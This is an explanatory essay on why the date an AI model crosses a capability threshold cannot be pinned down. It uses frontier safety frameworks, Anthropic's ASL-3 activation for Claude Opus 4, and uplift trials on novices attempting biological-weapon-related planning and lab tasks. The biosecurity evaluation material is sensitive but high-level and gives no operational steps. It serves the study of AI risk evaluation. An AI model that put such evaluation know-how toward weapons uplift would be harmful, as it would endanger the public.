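# Why the date on which an AI model crosses a capability threshold cannot be observed

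## What a capability threshold is, and what it would mean to date its crossing

A capability threshold is a level of ability that an AI developer picks in advance, promising to have stronger safeguards in place once one of its models reaches it. The ability is usually a dangerous one, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The safeguards range from filters on a model's answers to tighter security around the files that hold the trained model.

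Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of its own policy. Twelve companies now have one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that lawmakers have begun to rely on these policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

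Because the promise has an if-then form, judging whether a company kept it requires knowing when the model gained the dangerous ability and when the safeguards began. Suppose a developer switches on new safeguards in June. If its model gained the ability that month, the developer kept its promise, but if the model gained it in March, people had access for three months without the protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the level it labels High, but during development for a model at the next level, Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The relevant date for a Critical threshold may therefore fall in the middle of a training run.

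That day is the crossing date: the first date on which some model of the developer truly has the ability that the threshold describes.

### Effects in the world and results on a test

Most thresholds describe what people could do with a model. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

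This definition is based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Let p₁ be the chance that a novice succeeds with the model, and p₀ the chance with 2021's tools alone. Uplift is how far p₁ exceeds p₀, and the model crosses the threshold when uplift becomes "meaningful". OpenAI's definition has no figure for meaningful uplift, and no rule on whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. The choice matters a lot when the chances are small. If p₀ is 0.1% and p₁ is 1%, the model has added less than one percentage point but made success ten times as likely.

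Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for automated research is more numerical. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve by the equivalent of a 9-fold scale-up in a year, so a doubled rate would mean about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one.

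OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement also includes a number. One of the two ways to meet it is for a model to bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI rightly calls this a lagging indicator, since nobody could confirm it until months after the speed-up began. It is also unclear whether the crossing date would be the first day of those months or the last.

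A threshold can instead be a test result. Anthropic's early policy had a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. OpenAI uses what it calls indicative thresholds, which are scores on automated tests that it chooses beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the real threshold. A score can be dated in a way that uplift cannot, because a model either gets 80% on a given afternoon or it doesn't. But the score doesn't establish whether a novice with the same model could really make a weapon, which is why OpenAI distinguishes indicative thresholds from real ones.

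Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or below on the criterion for quantitative risk thresholds, and a score of 10% means that a company barely acknowledged the point. The frameworks repeatedly used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying what would count as meaningful. OpenAI stood out for its one-fifth measure. The scores cover only published text, so a company with precise but unpublished criteria would still score badly, but outsiders trying to date a crossing have only the published text.

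Cybersecurity thresholds have similar problems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the industry's definitions and found vague qualifiers ("material", "significant"), comparisons without a clear baseline, and yes/no cut-offs where other industries would use probabilities. A few definitions included numbers. The startup Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed a doubling of operators' productivity on key hacking tasks in an early draft, but later dropped that threshold.

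These numbers are of limited help. Magic's tenfold fall concerns criminals' budgets, which no test of a model measures directly. Jackson and colleagues propose to address this with a probabilistic model that combines test results with expert opinion and data on real attacks. This would usefully make the uncertainty explicit, but it would not date the crossing, because the day on which an estimated risk passes some percentage shows only when the estimate changed.

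### From ability to announcement

Between the ability and the public record lie several steps, and each can have its own date.

A model gains the ability at some point during training, or during the later work that turns the raw model into a product, and is tested for it afterwards. The tests are proxy evaluations, meaning a quiz, a simulated task or an expert's review that stands in for the real ability. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model can supply sensitive information across five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It backs up these automated tests with what it calls deep dives, which may include expert probing or laboratory studies.

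The next step is the verdict, the developer's conclusion from its tests. At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A score past the indicative threshold does not by itself determine the verdict, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" about things like the quality of the tests. The last step is the announcement, which may come the next day or months later.

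A developer may conclude that a model is below a threshold, that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, or that the model is at or above it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded in the public log of changes to its policy that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish with confidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a threshold for hacking abilities. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was at or above the threshold.

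OpenAI was unusually candid about dates in its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its verdict on 6 August, the night before the announcement. The announcement doesn't give the date on which Astra gained whatever ability it had, or any way to work it out. The verdict was stronger than one reached 25 days earlier, which OpenAI attributed to more evidence and additional evaluations. So 6 August is when the evidence became good enough, which may be long after Astra gained the ability.

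The gaps are sometimes longer. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models help with biological work, and complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A verdict based on such a trial therefore applies to a model that the developer has already surpassed.

### Interval censoring

Statisticians call an event interval-censored when its date is known only to fall between two observations. For example, a patient might test negative for an infection on 1 March and positive on 1 September. If both results are right, and people do not recover from the infection without treatment, the patient caught it after 1 March and no later than 1 September. The infection has a real date, but the two tests narrow it only to that interval.

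For a capability threshold, let C be the crossing date, L the date of the last accepted "below" verdict and R the date of the first accepted "at or above" verdict, with each verdict dated by its test. Then

L < C ≤ R, or in interval notation, C ∈ (L, R].

The interval (L, R], called the bracket, excludes L because the model tested that day lacked the ability, and includes R because the model tested that day had it. One end is missing in two cases. If the first model tested was already at or above the threshold, the crossing is left-censored, and we know only that C ≤ R. If every accepted verdict so far is "below", the crossing is right-censored, and we know only that C > L. A verdict of "cannot rule it out" does not establish either end.

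Here is an invented example. A developer tests three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, in the course of one year.

| Model | Date of test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 January | below |
| Birch | 20 April | below |
| Cedar | 30 September | at or above |

Birch's test gives L and Cedar's gives R, so the crossing came after 20 April and no later than 30 September, a bracket of 163 days. Given Birch's result, Ash's test does not narrow the bracket further. If the developer had been unable to rule out the threshold for Birch, L would move back to Ash's test on 10 January, and the bracket would grow by 100 days, to 263.

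It also matters which date in the chain one uses. Suppose the developer announced Cedar's result on 20 October. Using that date as R only widens the bracket, which still contains the crossing. But using a publication date as L can wrongly exclude the crossing. If the developer published Birch's "below" verdict on 15 May and an outsider used that date as L, the outsider would rule out every day from 21 April to 15 May without evidence, even though a stronger model could have finished training in those weeks.

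### Why no day inside the bracket is likelier than another

It is tempting to pick a date anyway, perhaps the midpoint, or a day close to R because the ability was there by then. The verdicts support neither choice. Take any candidate date c and ask how probable the observed verdicts would be if the crossing had happened on that date. With correct verdicts the answer is

P(verdicts | C = c) = 1 if L < c ≤ R, and 0 otherwise.

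The test results are equally probable whether the crossing happened on 21 April, 12 July or 30 September. In statistical terms, the likelihood is flat across the bracket. Someone who began with a probability distribution over crossing dates should discard the part outside the bracket and scale up the rest. The distribution keeps its shape inside the bracket, so any preference for July over May was there before the tests.

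Preferring one date over the others requires an assumption about how ability grows. Suppose, generously, that the developer has a scale that measures the ability itself, with the threshold at 100, and that Birch scored 60 and Cedar 140. If ability rose in a straight line between the two tests, it passed 100 halfway, around 10 July. If it rose by a constant percentage each day, it passed 100 around 27 July. If nothing changed until the developer began to train Cedar on 1 August, the crossing came in August or September. All three paths fit both scores. The last is probably closest to how developers work, since a company's best model improves when it trains a new one, but an outsider rarely knows when a training run began, let alone when in the run the ability appeared.

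No date in the bracket is more than 82 days from the midpoint, so using the midpoint limits the worst error. But this gives no reason to think that the crossing happened in July. Any calculation of lead time, the time from an early warning to the crossing, is also uncertain by the width of the bracket.

### What the bracket takes for granted

The bracket assumes, among other things, that ability does not fall from one model to the next. Suppose the developer had trained a large experimental model in March that had the ability, and Birch was a smaller, cheaper model that lacked it. The verdict on Birch would be correct, but the crossing would have happened in March, before the bracket opens. Developers do build smaller models alongside their largest ones, so the bracket may miss the crossing whenever L comes from a model that was not the developer's best.

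Both verdicts also have to be right, and each can be wrong for different reasons. A "below" verdict depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A better technique found later can overturn the verdict even if the model hasn't changed. An "at or above" verdict is less prone to that error, but it can be wrong if the proxy was too easy. Anthropic found that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but it did not consider this a strong argument that the risk was high.

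The definition also has to stay fixed, and developers have a poor record of keeping it so. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers noticed that its wording on AI research could mean a doubling of either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. These are very different events and would probably have different dates. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July and was still current on the policy page last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August, after Astra came near the Critical level for hacking.

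Vague wording is a deeper problem, because interval censoring presupposes a true date C that is definite but hidden. If "meaningful" has no settled meaning, two careful people with complete knowledge of every model could still choose different days, and more testing would not resolve their disagreement. Anthropic's defence is that AI is at too early a stage for it to specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but until a company settles its criteria, the crossing date is in effect unsettled too.

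### Three obstacles

Even with a clear and stable definition, developers face three practical obstacles to giving a narrow range of dates that outsiders can trust. The most basic is that nobody observes uplift directly. A direct test of OpenAI's biology threshold would give one group of novices the model and another the tools of 2021, then count how many in each group made a weapon. No one is going to run that test, and although researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks, they then have to argue that success at those tasks carries over to the dangerous ones.

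Checkpoints, the saved versions of a model on which developers run their tests, are also sparse. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had allowed better elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is sensible because rushed tests give less reliable verdicts, but testing less often widens the period in which a crossing could have occurred. A six-month schedule alone narrows the date only to a window of about 180 days. Most companies promise less than this. Seven of the twelve in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored 10% or below on committing to any regular frequency of evaluation.

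The remaining obstacle is that developers and outside researchers revise their conclusions, sometimes long after the tests. New evidence can turn "cannot rule it out" into "at or above", as happened with Astra. A company can also drop its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Elon Musk's company xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework, that its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking, and that the final framework, published that August, no longer contained the thresholds. In the invented example, if the developer withdrew its verdict on Cedar the following spring, R would disappear. The crossing could then no longer be placed within the 163-day bracket, and it might not have happened at all.

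## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: safeguards switched on without a finding that the threshold was crossed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, alongside the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, out of concern that people might use it to make biological weapons. Anthropic did this without concluding that Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold, so the release date can't be taken as the date of crossing. The *System Card* (2025), which describes the tests on both models, states that "we have not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold.

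### The rule Anthropic applied

At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models ran under ASL-2, which meant training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding against opportunistic theft. On the day of the release, Anthropic said that ASL-3 used separate AI models, called classifiers, to monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of answers about weapons. ASL-3 also included more than 100 security controls to make the model harder for criminals and other non-state groups to steal.

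The ASL-3 threshold concerned help with weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps that threshold but removes radiological and nuclear weapons from it. The ASL-3 baseline was the tools available in 2023.

The rule did not wait for proof of danger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic showed that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Write A for the model's ability, T for the threshold and m for a safety margin. ASL-2 was enough only if the evidence showed that

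A < T − m.

So a model could end up under ASL-3 because it was over the threshold, just below it, or far below it but the tests were too weak to show it. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

The policy also had no figure for m. An earlier version had mentioned a sixfold buffer in scale, but Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The test in version 2.2 was instead whether a model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in the methods outsiders could use to improve it.

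The date of the switch also depended partly on planning. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next, most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). If Anthropic had delayed the launch of Opus 4 to July, it would presumably have delayed the activation too, even though the model's abilities would have been the same.

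### The trial with human participants

Anthropic used rule-out tests to show that a model was below a threshold, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked the ability. It used rule-in tests to show that a model had reached the threshold, but these are harder to run because they usually involve human participants. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests. They could have supplied the left end of the bracket, but doing too well on a rule-out test does not show that a model has reached the threshold.

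A planning trial came closest to measuring uplift directly. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 outside participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (± 13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic divided these averages by the control score to calculate an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

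Anthropic had said that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. That was the right decision given how few people took part. If the ± figures are the spread between individuals, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the ratio is 1.8 to 3.6. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%.

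The ratio also depended on which version of the grading rubric was used. In February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a ratio of about 2.1 for that model. Deloitte then updated its rubric, and the same model's ratio fell to 1.53. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5, well over the 2.8 limit. Outsiders cannot check this because the rubric is not public.

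The trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have carried one out. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake. With no successes in either group, the trial gives no estimate of p₁/p₀, the ratio of a novice's chances of success with and without the model, and 2.53 is only a ratio of rubric scores. The failures are not very reassuring either, because zero successes among nine people is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 28%.

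Anthropic was open about most of this. It called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from trial results. It had also funded longer studies of laboratory skills, on which a randomised laboratory trial can provide evidence.

### Expert questioning and automated tests

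Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days red-teaming the models by questioning them. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Red-teaming is a good way to find out what a model knows, because an expert can press on a vague answer and recognise a wrong one. A novice can't do either, so an expert's success with the model doesn't show that a novice would succeed. The red-teaming had no control group, and Anthropic set no pass mark. It asked the experts to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk, which is close to asking them for the evaluation's conclusion.

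The knowledge tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 both beat the expert virologists' average of 22.1% on a difficult virology quiz by the non-profit SecureBio, so the quiz could not distinguish Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared, from Opus 4, which it had not. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17, far short of the pass mark of 27. Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Its reported score for Sonnet 3.7 changed from 17 in the February report to 18 in the May one, which slightly supports that concern.

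Opus 4 did best on two long virology tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would count towards ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% towards ruling it in.

| Measure | Anthropic's limits | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to control | acceptable up to 2.8; worrying from 5 | 1.53 (first reported as 2.1) | 1.70 | 2.53 |
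| Long virology tasks | rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 69.7% (one task, February scoring) | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 or 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Verdict | | sufficiently far below | below | cannot rule out |

No single test limit decided Anthropic's verdict on a model. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Both Sonnet models scored in the uncertain middle range on the same kind of task, and Anthropic still cleared them. Weighing all the evidence together is reasonable when each test is this imperfect, but an outsider who had only the scores could not have worked out the verdicts.

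### Epoch AI's critique

Soon after the release, the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which covers eight companies. Its main argument is about automatically graded question sets, which made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A poor score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because real laboratory work is much messier than a quiz. Models now get high scores on most of the public tests, so the results are mostly no longer informative.

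Epoch AI also complained that companies publish too little for anyone to interpret the remaining tests, and used Anthropic's trial as its example. Anthropic called an uplift of 5 worrying, but the control group scored 25%, so the assisted group would have to average 125%. If marks stop at 100%, the ratio can never exceed 4, and no model could have reached that level. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a difference in scores, it would require 105%. Under the February report's more usable standard, an average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and one below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. The group assisted by Opus 4 averaged 63%, which falls between the two.

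Secrecy about weapons explains some of the gaps, but it hardly explains the failure to state the range of possible scores. Epoch AI also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little or under-report their findings, since a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. It suggested that outside evaluations might deserve more trust.

Sceptics of the whole threat object that the tests leave out the physical work of making a weapon, which takes manual skill learned through practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Epoch AI thought these objections had some merit but were not decisive. Virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to laboratories. Physical trials could also mislead, overstating uplift if the organisers supplied a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get, or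 understating it if the participants had less time and motivation than an attacker.

Epoch AI concluded that the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These positions are consistent because the policy required safeguards when Anthropic was in doubt, and weak tests are a reason for doubt.

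There was even less evidence from other companies. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, lists a trial only for Anthropic. Epoch AI said that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini, a broadly comparable model, would have done in Anthropic's trial. Dating the first crossing by any company is therefore even harder than dating Anthropic's.

### Why Anthropic acted anyway

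Anthropic said it moved early because it wanted the protections ready before it definitely needed them, and because it expected its first attempt to be flawed and wanted to start improving it. It added that testing takes longer to produce a firm result as models get closer to a threshold, so waiting for one could have meant a long delay.

Anthropic also argued from caution. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan's claim was that the model was close enough that Anthropic could not rule the risk out.

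This can be put in simple decision theory. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the expected harm from leaving such a model under the weaker safeguards, and K the cost of stronger safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Switching them on is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)K, which rearranges to

p > K / (H + K).

If H is 20 times K, the safeguards are worth having once p exceeds about 5%. The ratio of 20 is invented, and Anthropic published no estimate of p. K was not zero, since classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. But for a risk on the scale of a pandemic, H is surely much larger than K, so a sensible company would switch on the safeguards even if it thought the model was probably below the threshold. The activation is therefore weak evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, even for someone who trusts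 Anthropic's judgement completely.

### The bracket has no right end

The left end comes from Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic judged in February 2025 to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Call the date of the tests behind that verdict L. They took place before the model's release, and Anthropic did not publish an exact date for them. Let D be the date of the final tests on Opus 4, no later than 22 May. There are two possibilities:

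- if Opus 4 had the ability, then L < C ≤ D;
- if it did not, and no other Anthropic model did, then C > D.

Anthropic "cannot rule out" that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, so the crossing date C could fall before or after the safeguards were activated on 22 May. We know only that C is later than L, the last date on which a crossing was ruled out, and we already knew that from Sonnet 3.7. The crossing date is therefore right-censored at L, and the activation date is not an upper bound.

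One can still treat the verdict as a statement of probability. If q is the probability that Opus 4 had the ability, then on the same assumptions the probability that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by D is also q. The verdict implies that Anthropic did not think q was negligible, but it is consistent with a q of 10% or 90%, so it is nearly useless for dating the crossing.

The finding that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold does not move the left end of the interval forward to May, because Sonnet 4 was the weaker of the two models. Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the next threshold up, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. The evaluation of Opus 4 therefore sets a left end for that higher threshold, although it sets neither end for the lower one.

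Even L is open to challenge. Sonnet 3.7 beat experts on the virology quiz and scored 69.7% on a long virology task, a result that Anthropic said could neither rule ASL-3 in nor out. Anthropic based its "below" verdict on the planning trial, the experts' opinions and the mistakes that remained in every plan. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. If that was true of Sonnet 3.7, the verdict was wrong and L has to move back to an earlier model or be dropped. RAND supports the claim with examples of detailed guidance from models. These show that the information is available, but without a comparison group they don't show how much it would help a novice.

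Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections from its first day on sale, so customers never used it without them, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. The remaining worry is that people may have used a dangerous model without these protections before the launch, either Sonnet 3.7 or an earlier model, or a model in use inside Anthropic.

### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating the model and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But the policy set no deadline for replacing "cannot rule out" with a definite finding. Its rules on timing covered when to test the next model.

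Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. A model met this standard after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation. Effective compute expresses better performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. Anthropic tracked the elicitation improvements by calendar time because it had no better measure. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time. Ideally, Anthropic would finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of either trigger.

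The rule allowed gaps of about seven months between verdicts. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, effective compute rises threefold in six months, so the six-month limit would have triggered an assessment before the fourfold limit did, and testing would have added about a month. Anthropic reached its verdicts on Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 about three months apart, so a finding that Opus 4 was over the threshold would have given a fairly narrow bracket for the crossing date. The bracket is open because Anthropic made no such finding, and more frequent testing with the same tools would not have closed it.

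Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Compared with Opus 4, the model met neither of the policy's triggers for new evaluations, so the policy did not require them, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests, but these were the kind least able to show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had little practical reason to settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The safeguards were already on, and only a finding that the model was safely below the threshold would have allowed Anthropic to relax them. The policy's incentives may have discouraged firm verdicts more generally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one justification for rewriting the policy in 2026 was that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a higher threshold reached, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

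Firmer statements came later and concerned later models. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's threat categories, lists CB-1, the successor to this threshold, as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as having the ability. The 2025 policy required this treatment in cases of doubt, so it is weaker than a finding that the models have the ability. If one accepts "likely crossed" as an "at or above" verdict and ignores the changes to the definition, Anthropic's bracket runs about fourteen months, from February 2025 to April 2026, and Opus 4 was released three months into it.

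## A randomised laboratory trial: measuring uplift directly

Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 compared written plans from groups of 8 to 10 people. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which novices worked in a real laboratory. This is the closest anyone has come to observing uplift directly. It was a randomised controlled trial, meaning that chance decided who could use AI, so a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the AI.

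*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported that access to language models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the work. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't exclude a doubling of the success rate.

### How the trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site let 76 of them use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before Active Site randomly assigned them to groups.

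Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of the tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave participants goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

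The team registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. It counted people who dropped out as failures. After the trial, but before learning which participants had used AI, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus.

### Results

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
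|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The ratio for the core tasks estimates p₁/p₀, which Anthropic's planning trial could not provide. The interval is so wide that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

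AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. The team did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, so one significant result is only modest evidence. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but those leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

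Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, gives this range as its best estimate. The model's estimate is probably a better guide than the raw count of nine successes, although the team had not planned this analysis in advance.

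Participants with AI lost confidence in its usefulness between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Why the interval is so wide

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were harder than expected. With a baseline of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting one to about 17%. A trial would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that baseline, by the standard formula.

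Outsiders had also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, predicted 8% and 16%.

### Later evidence

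AI has helped novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions, coding and other computer-based work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet in this study, but made no significant gain in the laboratory study. The two studies measured different things, and answering a question correctly is much easier than completing weeks of practical work.

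A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn only by doing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with researchers from SecureBio and RAND, tested this explanation by reviewing the Active Site participants' AI conversations and notebooks. They found that the models had often given bad advice. On the DNA task, the original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

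This matters for dating the threshold crossing because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can correct a novice's poor manual technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but novices who get correct advice might still get stuck at a later stage.

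No published laboratory trial appears to have tested a 2026 model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned laboratory work with either the company's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no practical work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

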